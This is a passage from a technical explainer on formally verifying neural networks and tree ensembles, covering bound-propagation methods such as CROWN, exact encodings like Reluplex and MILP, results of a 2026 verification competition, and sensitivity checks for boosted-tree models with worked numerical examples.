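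This proves the property without any splitting, and the limit of 0.5 is the true minimum. The improvement comes from simplifying $x_1 - x_1/2$ to $x_1/2$, which isn't possible with interval bounds because they replace both terms with numbers first.

CROWN, a method from 2018, applies this idea to networks with many layers. It works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with a line above or below its graph. When the goal is a lower limit on the output, a unit that pushes the output down, as $h_2$ does, needs a line above its graph. The result is a linear formula in the input variables alone. Its lowest value is easy to find by setting each variable to whichever end of its range makes the total smaller.

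Any line $\alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 can serve as the lower line, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge \alpha z$ for all of them. In the example, the slope affects the upper limit on $y$, which is $2.5 - \alpha$. A slope of 0 gives 2.5, the same as interval bounds, and a slope of 1 gives the true maximum of 1.5. The refinement α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used to train networks. Every slope in this range gives valid limits, though a bad choice makes them looser.

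### Branch and bound

Linear bounds also fail sometimes. Let $x_1$ range from 0 to 2 as before, and let $x_2$ now range from 0 to 0.5 at the same time. Both units become unstable. The line above the second is $h_2 \le 0.6(x_1 + x_2)$, and the best slope for the first turns out to be 0.6. This gives

$$y \ \ge\ 0.6(x_1 - x_2) - 0.6(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5 = 0.5 - 1.2\,x_2$$

which falls to −0.1 at $x_2 = 0.5$. The true minimum is 0.5, so the property holds, but no choice of slope can prove it.

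Branch and bound splits the problem into two cases, one with the second unit off and the other with it on. If it is off, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = h_1 + 0.5$, which is at least 0.5. If it is on, then $h_2$ is exactly $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and since $h_1$ is never less than $x_1 - x_2$,

$$y \ \ge\ (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.5 = 1.5 - 2\,x_2 \ \ge\ 0.5$$

Both cases are proved, so the property holds for the whole box.

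Splitting on the first unit would have been less useful. When that unit is on, $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and the lower limit becomes $0.5 + 0.4\,x_1 - 1.6\,x_2$. Its lowest value in the box is −0.3, at $(0, 0.5)$, but the first unit is off at that input, so the input doesn't belong to this case. β-CROWN uses the condition that defines the case to tighten the limit. Because $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0 whenever the unit is on, subtracting any positive multiple $\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ from the lower limit leaves it sound. With $\beta = 0.4$, the lowest value rises from −0.3 to −0.1. This is still negative, so the verifier would have to split on the second unit as well, or tighten the limits on its input. On large networks, the order in which a verifier splits units can determine whether it finds a proof before it times out.

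The same procedure finds violations. If $x_2$ may go up to 0.8, the limit with the second unit on falls to −0.1. Running the network at $(2, 0.8)$, one of the inputs where the limit is lowest, gives $1.2 - 1.8 + 0.5 = -0.1$, which confirms that this input is a counterexample.

Once a verifier has split on every unstable unit, each remaining case contains only linear formulas, so the verifier can solve it exactly. This makes branch and bound complete if it splits for long enough, but thirty unstable units can produce about a billion cases. α,β-CROWN combines all these techniques and runs them on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of unit outputs.

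### Exact encodings

Reluplex, the SMT solver from Katz and colleagues, works on an exact description of the network. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts Reluplex to image networks, the solver temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input and corrects these inconsistencies as it runs.

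Take the search for an $x_2$ between 0 and 1 that makes $y \le 0$ when $x_1 = 1$. The units' inputs are $z_1 = 1 - x_2$ and $z_2 = x_2$. A search could go like this:

| Step | $x_2$ | $z_1$ | $h_1$ | $z_2$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the linear constraints only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | both units |
| Raise $z_2$ to match $h_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | first unit |
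| Raise $h_1$ to match $z_1$, then $h_2$ to keep $y \le 0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | second unit |
| Raise $z_2$ to match $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | first unit |
| Lower $h_1$ to match $z_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | nothing |

The last row gives a counterexample, $x_2 = 1$, which the solver found without splitting any unit into cases. If the same unit keeps needing repair, Reluplex splits it into cases, which guarantees that the search ends. Marabou, which Athavale and colleagues used, is the successor to Reluplex.

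A MILP encoding represents each unstable unit with an extra variable $a$ that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and four constraints:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a)$$

If $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $h$ to be 0. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $h$ to equal $z$. Minimising $y$ under these constraints gives its exact lowest value, which is 0.5 in the first example.

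MILP solvers usually begin by letting $a$ take fractional values, which makes the problem easy. For $h_2$ in the first example, the last two constraints become $h_2 \le a$ and $h_2 \le x_1 - a$. Adding them gives $2h_2 \le x_1$, the same linear bound as before. The two approaches are therefore closely related, and both depend on tight limits for each unit's input. If the only known limits on $z$ were −100 and 100, the sum would give $h_2 \le (x_1 + 99)/2$, which allows values around 50 for a unit that never exceeds 1. For this reason, on smaller networks, α,β-CROWN uses α-CROWN to tighten these limits before calling a MILP solver.

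Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete when the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear, making it equal in difficulty to 3-SAT in this sense. The problem is NP-hard, but a violation is quick to confirm once found. Given the on/off state of every unit at the violating input, the network reduces to linear formulas, which can be checked quickly for a solution.

The 2026 competition included 100 random 3-SAT formulas encoded as ReLU networks, with up to 100 true/false variables each. Four of the verifiers solved all of them. Random formulas of this size are much easier than the worst case.

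### Following one variable along a line

The check is much easier than in the general case when only one variable of a fixed input may change. The permitted inputs then form a line segment, along which a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows that a program can find every linear piece.

Let $x_2$ run from −1 to 2 in the example while $x_1$ stays at 1. The first unit's input, $1 - x_2$, falls from 2 to −1 and crosses zero at $x_2 = 1$. The second unit's input is $x_2$ itself, which crosses zero at 0. These crossings are the only places where the output can bend, so four runs of the network describe it completely:

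| $x_2$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Between 0 and 1 the output is $y = 1.5 - 2x_2$, which reaches 0 at $x_2 = 0.75$. An increase of 0.75 therefore changes the verdict, and no decrease does, since $y$ keeps rising as $x_2$ falls. One pass gives both limits, without the repeated halving that a yes-or-no verifier requires. It also shows that the network never returns to approval beyond the limit.

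With more layers, the program follows each straight piece through the next layer, where new crossings may divide it further. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that $l$ layers of $d$ ReLU units produce at most on the order of $d^l$ pieces. For a fixed number of layers, the work therefore grows only as a power of the network's width, whereas the number of possible on/off patterns is $2^{dl}$. The number of pieces can still become very large in a very deep network, but most units were stable in practice. Their program often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

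The line can follow several variables at once. In the paper's loan example, a 20-year-old who earns 30,000 dollars a year expects that income to rise steadily to 50,000 by age 30. A toy network computes an approval score and an extra premium from age and income. Tracing the line shows that the score stays at zero until the applicant is 23 years and 4 months old and then starts to climb, and that the premium disappears at 26 years and 8 months.

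On one of the aircraft networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur varied only the distance to an intruder on a head-on course. They found a stretch where the network advises a strong left turn within a range where it otherwise advises a weak one. A plot based on sampled distances had missed it. They suggest running checks like this first, since a violation found this way makes the slower search of the whole box unnecessary.

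Researchers can also use exact tracing to check integrated gradients, a popular method for explaining predictions. The method divides a prediction among the input variables by adding up the network's slopes along a line from a neutral starting input to the actual one. Earlier programs approximated this sum from a limited number of points. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed it exactly for three image classifiers and found that the usual approximation was off by 25 to 45%. Errors that large could easily change how the variables rank.

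None of this applies when several variables vary independently. The permitted inputs then fill an area or a higher-dimensional region, and the number of pieces grows quickly with each added dimension.

### Any few variables out of many

Sometimes a few inputs may be corrupt and nobody knows which. Das and colleagues describe a property for this case, in which any $k$ variables may take any values while the rest stay fixed. Each choice of $k$ variables is a separate problem. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, which is manageable, but the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit form about 80 million sets of three.

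Verifiers reduce the number of proofs needed by checking larger sets of pixels, chosen so that every set of three lies inside at least one of them. A proof for a larger set covers every set of three inside it. Verifiers can also save time by reusing parts of old proofs. Suppose a verifier has already shown that a box of values at the second layer always leads to the right answer. If a new problem produces a second-layer box that fits inside the old one, the verifier can stop there.

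The savings have been modest. Das and colleagues' tool FastCert, which decides where in the network to store such boxes and when not to store them, ran on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of reusing them. They attribute the difficulty to unstable units. Changes to different variables make different units unstable, and a stored box general enough to cover all these changes is often too loose to prove anything.

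### Monotonicity and global sensitivity

With $x_2 = 0$, raising $x_1$ never lowers the output of the small network. Global monotonicity requires this for every value of $x_2$. A verifier therefore looks for two inputs that agree on $x_2$, where the one with the higher $x_1$ gets the lower output:

$$x_2 = x'_2, \qquad x_1 \le x'_1, \qquad y > y'$$

One solution is the pair $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, with outputs of 0.5 and −0.5. When $x_2 = 1$, the first unit stays off until $x_1$ exceeds 1, so only the second unit responds, and it lowers the output. The pair also shows that the network is globally sensitive to $x_1$, because the two inputs differ only in $x_1$ and receive opposite classifications.

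Raising $x_2$ never raises the output. To prove this with bounds, a verifier has to track the difference between the two copies of the network. If it bounds the copies separately, both get the same interval, which doesn't show which output is larger. Raising $x_2$ lowers the first unit's input and raises the second's by the same amount. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so $h'_1 \le h_1$ and $h'_2 \ge h_2$. The output is $y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5$, so $y' \le y$ for every pair of inputs.

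Until this year, the competition's standard file format couldn't describe properties that involve running the same network twice. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, can. PyRAT's developers say their tool handles such properties with shapes that record how values in one copy of the network relate to values in the other.

One new set of problems tested monotonicity on the aircraft networks. All 50 properties were false, and four tools found counterexamples to every one. This shows that the tools can refute monotonicity on small networks, but not that they can prove it. α,β-CROWN did prove monotonicity requirements on a set of networks for database and video-streaming systems, with up to 37 million parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts). It proved all 194 problems for these networks, which also included limits on prediction errors.

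### Two early studies of single variables

*FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia from the activity of five genes. The network had 20 hidden units, and the researchers trained it on samples from 38 patients and tested it on samples from 34. Most work on network verification at the time concerned images, where a single pixel rarely means anything. The researchers used nuXmv, a model checker (a program that searches the states a system can reach for one that violates a property). They started by allowing large changes to the gene measurements, then lowered the limit until nuXmv could find no change that led to a wrong diagnosis.

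The limit was ±11%. Changes to the measurements within that range never altered the diagnosis of a test patient whom the network had diagnosed correctly. Some patients were close to the dividing line between the two diagnoses, while others kept the right diagnosis even with changes of 50%. The wrong diagnoses were mostly of patients with the rarer type of leukaemia in the training data, about 70% of which was the other type.

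But Naseer and colleagues considered only whole percentages. That leaves 23 possible changes per gene, or about 6.4 million combinations for five genes, and doesn't cover a change of 7.5%, for example. The network might misdiagnose someone at a value between two checked ones, just as the loan model that fails at a single dollar amount passes a test of every tenth dollar.

Their findings about individual genes are weaker still. They collected counterexamples and looked for patterns. The fifth input never increased in these counterexamples, and the second increased more often than it decreased. However, they hadn't tried to find every counterexample, and several genes changed at once. To prove that the fifth input is harmless on its own, they would have had to change it alone and rule out every violation.

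The method was also slow, because it listed each combination of changes as a separate state. A follow-up paper, *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023), represented the changes by symbols instead. For a heart-disease network with four changing inputs and limits of ±10%, this reduced the number of states from 388,963 to three. The new tool was up to 8,000 times faster and handled networks with about 80 times as many parameters. The paper also defined sensitivity separately for each input.

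Grese and Pasareanu based their guidance on a 2021 study with Erfan Pakdamanian. They analyzed a network that predicts how quickly a driver will react when a partly automated car hands back control. They used Marabou to measure how sensitive the network was to an increase and to a decrease in each input. This showed them which measurements of the driver had to be accurate and in which direction an error would matter.

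To get guarantees that covered more than one driver at a time, they also grouped similar drivers with the same label, took the centre of each group and had the verifier find how far from it the prediction stays the same. The resulting safe regions can serve as a check while the car is in use. If a new driver's measurements fall inside one, the network's prediction is proven to match the one at that group's centre. If not, the car can treat the prediction with more caution. Counterexamples the verifier finds can be used in further training.

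### The 2026 competition

The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe provides the best evidence of what verifiers can do today. Its main track had 24 sets of problems. Tools earn points for each answer, and on each set the best tool then gets a score of 100 and the others a proportional share, so a set of 12 problems counts as much as one of 1,080. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, a programming agent that wrote the code.

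α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems came from a single set with very small networks, all of which it solved. Without that set, its share was 91%. Neither figure estimates how often a verifier would succeed on a company's own model, since the designers of each set choose the networks, the size of the changes and the time allowed. Some also remove problems that are too easy.

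The results also show how much branch and bound adds. The organisers entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs, partly because it took part in only 17 of the sets. Even so, simple methods seem much better at finding faults than at proving that there are none.

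Size alone says little about how hard a network is to verify:

| Problems | Parameters | Number | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. Some of its problems allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters. They recognise objects in small images with an accuracy of about 60%, and the permitted change was the smallest step in a pixel's brightness. Transformers multiply values that both depend on the input, and they contain curved functions as well as ReLUs, so straight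 lines fit these operations less closely.

On these transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. This result calls for caution because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets, and the designers had removed the transformer problems for which they could find counterexamples. They warn that the remaining problems may not reveal an unsound verifier.

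The best tool on each set solved at least 63% of the problems. The lowest rate was on a set of 60 problems about image classifiers that researchers had trained to be easy to verify. This was a demanding selection that included 18 problems α,β-CROWN had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds in the earlier trial. On the aircraft networks, three tools solved every problem, often in two or three seconds each.

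### Language models

Large language models are far beyond this range. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many as VGG-16, and some later models have more than a trillion. Large language models are also transformers, the kind of network on which the winning verifier couldn't solve more than a third of the problems at 76,000 parameters.

Language models pose a separate problem because their inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No position in the text stands for a fixed quantity such as income, and the same fact can appear in many places and wordings. A token also has no values slightly above and below it, so there is no natural interval to put around it. For one fixed prompt with a blank for a whole-number income, someone could verify the property for that wording by running the model on every income in a range, provided that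 the model always gives the same answer to the same text. Any change to the wording would require repeating all the runs.

The competition's language problems avoid these difficulties by verifying a much smaller network. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units uses the list to classify the sentence, for instance as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. Researchers generated variations of each sentence with the same meaning and computed the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The verifier checks whether every point in the box gets the right label. Of 1,080 boxes, 418 passed and 662 contained a point that got the wrong label.

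Such a proof covers every variation inside the box, including ones nobody thought of. But it doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. A violation may also be a list of numbers that no sentence would produce.

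## How the check is done for tree ensembles

Two inputs that lie on the same side of every threshold in a tree ensemble reach the same leaves and so get the same score. The thresholds therefore divide the input space into box-shaped cells, each with a constant score, and the scores of all the cells describe the model completely.

The small television model from Ahmad and colleagues is easy to take apart in this way. Its three variables each run from 0 to 30, and its score is the sum of two trees:

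$$T_1 = \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if } x_1 < 10,\ x_2 < 5 \\ 1.1 & \text{if } x_1 < 10,\ x_2 \ge 5 \\ 1.2 & \text{if } x_1 \ge 10,\ x_3 < 10 \\ 1.1 & \text{if } x_1 \ge 10,\ x_3 \ge 10 \end{cases} \qquad T_2 = \begin{cases} -1.2 & \text{if } x_2 < 3,\ x_3 < 15 \\ 0.6 & \text{if } x_2 < 3,\ x_3 \ge 15 \\ 10 & \text{if } x_2 \ge 3,\ x_1 < 7 \\ -10 & \text{if } x_2 \ge 3,\ x_1 \ge 7 \end{cases}$$

The model recommends a show if the score is zero or more. The thresholds are 7 and 10 for $x_1$, 3 and 5 for $x_2$, and 10 and 15 for $x_3$. They split the range of each variable into three intervals, which makes 27 cells.

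### One variable of one input

If only one variable of a known input may change, nobody needs a solver. Take the viewer $(6, 4, 14)$ and let $x_1$ vary over its whole range. One run of the model per interval is enough:

| $x_1$ | below 7 | 7 to 10 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Second tree | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Score | 10.1 | −9.9 | −8.9 |

The recommendation disappears when $x_1$ reaches 7 and stays absent at all higher values. If $x_1$ may move by at most 0.5 either way, all permitted values lie in the first interval, and a single run proves that the output doesn't change.

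This scan covers every value of the variable, because the score is constant between neighboring thresholds and the scan tests each interval. It would therefore find the bad dollar in the loan model, which ten thousand evenly spaced tests missed. A variable with 500 thresholds takes at most 501 runs. The method is similar to tracing a ReLU network along a line, but simpler, because the thresholds can be read from the trees beforehand. The scores also show whether the model is monotone along the line and whether it has a glitch there.

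In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) applied single-variable checks to images of handwritten digits. For each pixel, they computed how far it could change on its own with the prediction guaranteed to stay the same. Many pixels could take any value. For some others, the guarantee covered only small changes in an ordinary model but larger ones in a model trained to be robust.

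Scanning becomes impractical when several variables change at once. Two variables with 500 thresholds each give about 250,000 combinations of intervals, and five such variables give about 30 trillion.

### Every input at once

A global check of $x_3$ has to consider every combination of the other two variables. For the television model this still fits in a table, which merges combinations with identical scores:

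| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ below 10 | $x_3$ from 10 to 15 | $x_3$ 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 10 | below 3 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| below 7 | 3 to 5 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| below 7 | 5 or more | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 7 to 10 | 3 to 5 | −9.9 | −9.9 | −9.9 |
| 7 to 10 | 5 or more | −8.9 | −8.9 | −8.9 |
| 10 or more | below 3 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 or more | 3 or more | −8.8 | −8.9 | −8.9 |

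Moving along a row changes only $x_3$. The first row contains the viewer $(6, 2, 14)$, whose score rises from −1.1 to 0.7 when $x_3$ rises to 17, so the model is sensitive to $x_3$. A margin of $p = 0.2$ requires one input to have a probability of at least 70% and the other at most 30%, which in terms of scores means

$$s \ge \delta \ \text{ and } \ s' \le -\delta, \qquad \delta = \ln\frac{0.5 + p}{0.5 - p} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

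No row contains two such scores. The first row fails because 0.7 is below 0.85, and the sixth fails because its lowest score is only −0.1. Since the table covers all 27 cells, this proves that no change to $x_3$ alone can move any viewer across the gap. A change to $x_1$ alone can, however. Raising it from 6 to 8 lowers the probability for the viewer $(6, 4, 14)$ from 99.996% to 0.005%, which easily meets the margin.

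Tables like this grow too fast to be useful for real models. Twenty variables with ten thresholds each would give $11^{20}$ cells, or about 700 billion billion.

### Why adding trees makes the problem hard

A single tree avoids this explosion because each leaf has one box, so a tree with 1,000 leaves has only 1,000 boxes to consider. To find the smallest change that alters a prediction, Chen and colleagues compute the distance from the input to the box of each leaf with a different prediction. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

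An ensemble of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has $32^{100}$ combinations of one leaf per tree. Most are impossible because the conditions for reaching their leaves contradict each other, but a verifier still has to work out which combinations can occur and what their leaf values add up to.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input with a positive score is NP-hard, but their proof doesn't cover single-variable sensitivity, where two inputs have to agree on all variables but one. Ahmad and colleagues therefore built a different reduction from 3-SAT. They take a formula with $m$ clauses and add a new variable $v$ and a clause that is true exactly when $v$ is true. Each of the $m + 1$ clauses becomes a tree of depth at most 3 that tests the clause's variables one after another and returns $1/(m+1)$ if the clause is true and −1 if it is false.

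If every clause is true, the total is 1. A single false clause brings it down to at most

$$-1 + \frac{m}{m+1} = -\frac{1}{m+1} < 0$$

If some assignment makes the original formula true, setting $v$ to true as well gives a score of 1. Switching only $v$ to false then makes the score negative, so the ensemble is sensitive to $v$. If no assignment makes the formula true, at least one clause is always false, so the score is negative whatever the value of $v$. A fast check of sensitivity to $v$ would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

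This proof requires trees of depth 3, because the version of the problem with two variables per clause is easy. Varshney and colleagues extended the result to trees of depth 1, which ask a single question each, by starting from a different problem. Subset sum asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target $k$. Each number $u$ becomes a tree that returns either $u$ or 0, and a final tree on a separate variable $w$ returns either $-k - 0.5$ or $-k + 0.5$. If the selected numbers add up to $S$, switching $w$ moves the score between

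$$S - k - 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad S - k + 0.5$$

Because $S$ and $k$ are whole numbers, these scores have opposite signs only if $S = k$. With the list 3, 5, 8 and a target of 11, selecting 3 and 8 gives scores of −0.5 and 0.5.

This result is surprising because variables in depth-1 trees don't interact. Each adds its own amount to the total, as in a points system. But subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If the leaf values are rounded to a few decimal places, a program can solve the problem quickly by listing all the totals such an ensemble can reach.

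Other restrictions also make the problem easier. Varshney and colleagues show that depth-1 ensembles are quick to check if only a few variables have to stay fixed. For local robustness, Chen and colleagues prove that an exact check of $K$ trees with up to $n$ leaves and $d$ variables takes time on the order of at most

$$\min\{\,n^K,\ (2Kn)^d\,\}$$

This is manageable for a handful of trees or a handful of variables.

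### Trees as constraints

Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP encoding has one 0-or-1 variable for each threshold and one variable for each leaf. Write $p_{j,t} = 1$ if $x_j < t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $l_1$ to $l_4$ stand for the leaves of the second television tree in the order listed above. The tree becomes

$$l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + l_4 = 1, \qquad l_1 + l_2 = p_{2,3}$$
$$l_1 \le p_{3,15} \le 1 - l_2, \qquad l_3 \le p_{1,7} \le 1 - l_4$$

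and its output is $-1.2\,l_1 + 0.6\,l_2 + 10\,l_3 - 10\,l_4$. For a viewer with $x_2 = 4$ and $x_1 = 8$, both $p_{2,3}$ and $p_{1,7}$ are 0. The second constraint then rules out the first two leaves and the last rules out the third, so $l_4$ must be 1 and the output is −10. One more kind of constraint keeps thresholds on the same variable consistent. For example, $p_{1,7} \le p_{1,10}$ holds because any number below 7 is also below 10.

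The leaf variables can take fractional values, but the constraints force them to 0 or 1 once the threshold variables are fixed, so the solver only has to split cases on the thresholds. Minimising the distance to the original input gives the smallest change that alters a prediction.

Dropping the whole-number requirement altogether works badly. When Chen and colleagues tried this on nine ordinary models, the resulting lower bound on the smallest harmful change was only between an eighth and a third of the true value, and the method saved little time on the largest models. Linear bounds of this kind are far more useful for neural networks.

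For global sensitivity, the encoding contains two copies of every variable. Thresholds on the variables that must not change get the same value in both copies, and the total must be at least $\delta$ in one copy and at most $-\delta$ in the other. Varshney and colleagues sped this up with two observations. If the path to a leaf never tests the chosen variable, both inputs reach that leaf or neither does, so its value cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other. The difference of at least $2\delta$ must therefore come from the remaining leaves.

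In the television model, a check of $x_3$ involves only the two leaves on the right of the first tree, with values 1.2 and 1.1, and the two on the left of the second, with values −1.2 and 0.6. They can contribute a difference of at most $0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9$. A margin of $p = 0.25$ requires a difference of about 2.2, so this constraint alone proves the model insensitive, and no search is needed. With $p = 0.2$ the required difference is about 1.7, so the solver has to search. Varshney and colleagues also have the solver maximize the difference. Any pair of inputs on opposite sides of the gap would be enough, but maximizing helps the solver choose which cases to try first.

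SMT solvers can work on a more literal description of the model, in which each tree is a nested if-then-else expression. VeriGB, which Einziger and colleagues published in 2019, checks the robustness of boosted trees in this way. The method is flexible because a formula can combine the trees with almost any logical condition on inputs and outputs, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that this flexibility makes it slower. A general SMT solver is built for problems that mix logic and arithmetic throughout, whereas a tree ensemble needs arithmetic only at the end, to add up the leaf values.

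The tool SensPB encodes the check as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over weighted sums of true/false variables. It represents each threshold and each tree node by one such variable. The weights must be whole numbers, so SensPB multiplies the leaf values by a precision factor $\alpha$ and rounds them in whichever direction makes a violation easier to find. If the constraints still have no solution, the model is insensitive. However, a reported pair of inputs may miss the required scores by up to $(m+1)/\alpha$ for an ensemble of $m$ trees, which is about 0.1 at the experiments' setting of $\alpha = 10m$. Running the model on both inputs shows whether the pair is genuine, and a larger $\alpha$ reduces the error.

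### Searching combinations of leaves

Other methods don't use a general-purpose solver. They search directly for combinations of leaves, one from each tree, that a single input can reach. In the television model, the first tree's leaf worth 1.2 requires $x_1 \ge 10$, and the second tree's leaf worth 10 requires $x_1 < 7$. Their boxes don't overlap, so no viewer can reach both. Of the 16 pairs of leaves, 11 are possible.

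Chen and colleagues turn this into a graph problem. Each leaf is a point, and a line connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all connected to one another. Every clique with one leaf from each tree corresponds to a combination of leaves that some input reaches, because if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point. For a local check, the method first deletes every leaf whose box no permitted change can reach.

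Finding all the cliques takes too long for large ensembles, so the method combines trees in small groups. It first adds up the highest leaf value of each tree, which gives an upper limit of $1.2 + 10 = 11.2$ for the television model. Merging the two trees removes the impossible pair of leaves and lowers the limit to the true maximum of 11.1. With many trees, each round of merging tightens the limit, and the user can stop at any point and still have a sound upper limit.

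On the nine ordinary models, this approach was between 3 and about 3,200 times as fast as the original MILP method. The largest changes it could prove harmless were 66% to 100% as large as the smallest harmful change. The largest speedup was on a model of particle-physics data, where the exact method took 68 minutes per input and the approximate one took 1.3 seconds.

Two other tools work with boxes of inputs. VoTE, by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, enumerates boxes and their outputs. Silva, by Ranzato and Zanella, uses abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once. If a box lies on both sides of a threshold, the analysis follows both branches. This technique suits trees well because a threshold splits a box exactly into two smaller boxes. By contrast, a neural network layer usually turns a box into a shape that a box can only approximate.

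Devos and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the merging method. It takes only a few steps, each much costlier than the last; nothing directs the effort to where it would improve the limit; and it produces a concrete input only if it runs to the end. Their tool, Veritas, instead builds up one combination at a time and always continues with the most promising one. To find the highest score in the television model, it starts with the four leaves of the first tree and adds to each the best leaf of the second tree that is still reachable:

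| Leaf of the first tree | Best reachable leaf of the second | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 ($x_1 < 10$) | 10 | 11.1 |
| 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 1.1 ($x_1 \ge 10$) | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The second row is the most promising, and completing it gives a real combination with a value of 11.1. No other row can exceed this, so the search ends without exploring the rest. With hundreds of trees, the estimates are rougher because the best leaves of the remaining trees may conflict with each other. But they are never too low, so the highest current estimate is always a valid upper limit.

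Veritas can also give these estimates less weight so that it completes combinations sooner. Each complete combination gives a concrete input, whose score is a lower limit on the maximum. A user who stops the search early therefore gets an interval that contains the maximum and an input whose score comes close to it. For questions about two inputs, such as which variable can change a score the most, the search alternates between extending two combinations.

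### Running times

Ahmad and colleagues compared three of these approaches on global sensitivity to single variables, with a limit of one hour per check. They wrote their own version of the SMT method and asked Veritas for the largest difference between two inputs:

| Model | Trees | Depth | SensPB | SMT | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 6 s | 57 s | 198 s |
| Cod-RNA (genetics) | 80 | 4 | 8 s | 106 s | 346 s |
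| Two handwritten digits | 50 | 6 | 15 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 100 | 8 | 1,188 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

The times are averages over the variables. SensPB also ran out of time on some variables of the Higgs model. The comparison with Veritas is somewhat unfair, because finding the largest difference is harder than finding one that is large enough.

A year later, Varshney and colleagues ran 1,290 checks on models with 4 to 800 trees, again allowing an hour for each but using only one processor core. SensPB timed out on 205 checks and the plain MILP encoding on 153. Their tool SViM, which uses an improved MILP encoding, finished them all. On checks that took at least a second, it was on average about five times as fast as SensPB and eight times as fast as plain MILP. SViM used the same solver and underlying encoding as plain MILP, so its gain over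 plain MILP came from the extra constraints and the goal of maximising the difference. In further tests, most of the improvement from the extra constraints came from the one on the remaining leaves.

Ahmad and colleagues say the tool can verify ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. In their list of models, however, the ensembles with 800 trees have an average depth of 4 or 5, and those with an average depth of 8 have 60 trees. Both sizes are still well within the range that companies use for tabular data such as loan applications. Ahmad and colleagues mention that XGBoost already performs remarkably well with 100 trees of depth 5 or 6.

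SViM also handles models with more than two possible answers. The user specifies two answers, and the tool looks for two inputs that differ only in the chosen variable, one receiving the first answer and the other the second. On 538 such checks, SViM never timed out, while plain MILP timed out 256 times. For six image and land-cover models with 100 trees each, SViM's average times ranged from 68 to 214 seconds.

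Allowing more variables to change made the checks faster. Varshney and colleagues tried up to five at once and attribute the speedup to a smaller search. The solver mainly has to find suitable values for the variables that both inputs share, and each variable allowed to differ reduces their number by one. Testing sex, age and postcode jointly may therefore take a lender no more computing time than testing one of them. In the local scan, by contrast, each added variable multiplies the computing time.

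### Counting sensitive cells

The television model is sensitive to both $x_1$ and $x_3$, but more so to $x_1$. Call a cell sensitive if changing only the chosen variable can move its score by more than 1.5. For $x_3$, 9 of the 27 cells in the table above are sensitive, all with $x_2$ below 3. For $x_1$, 18 cells are sensitive.

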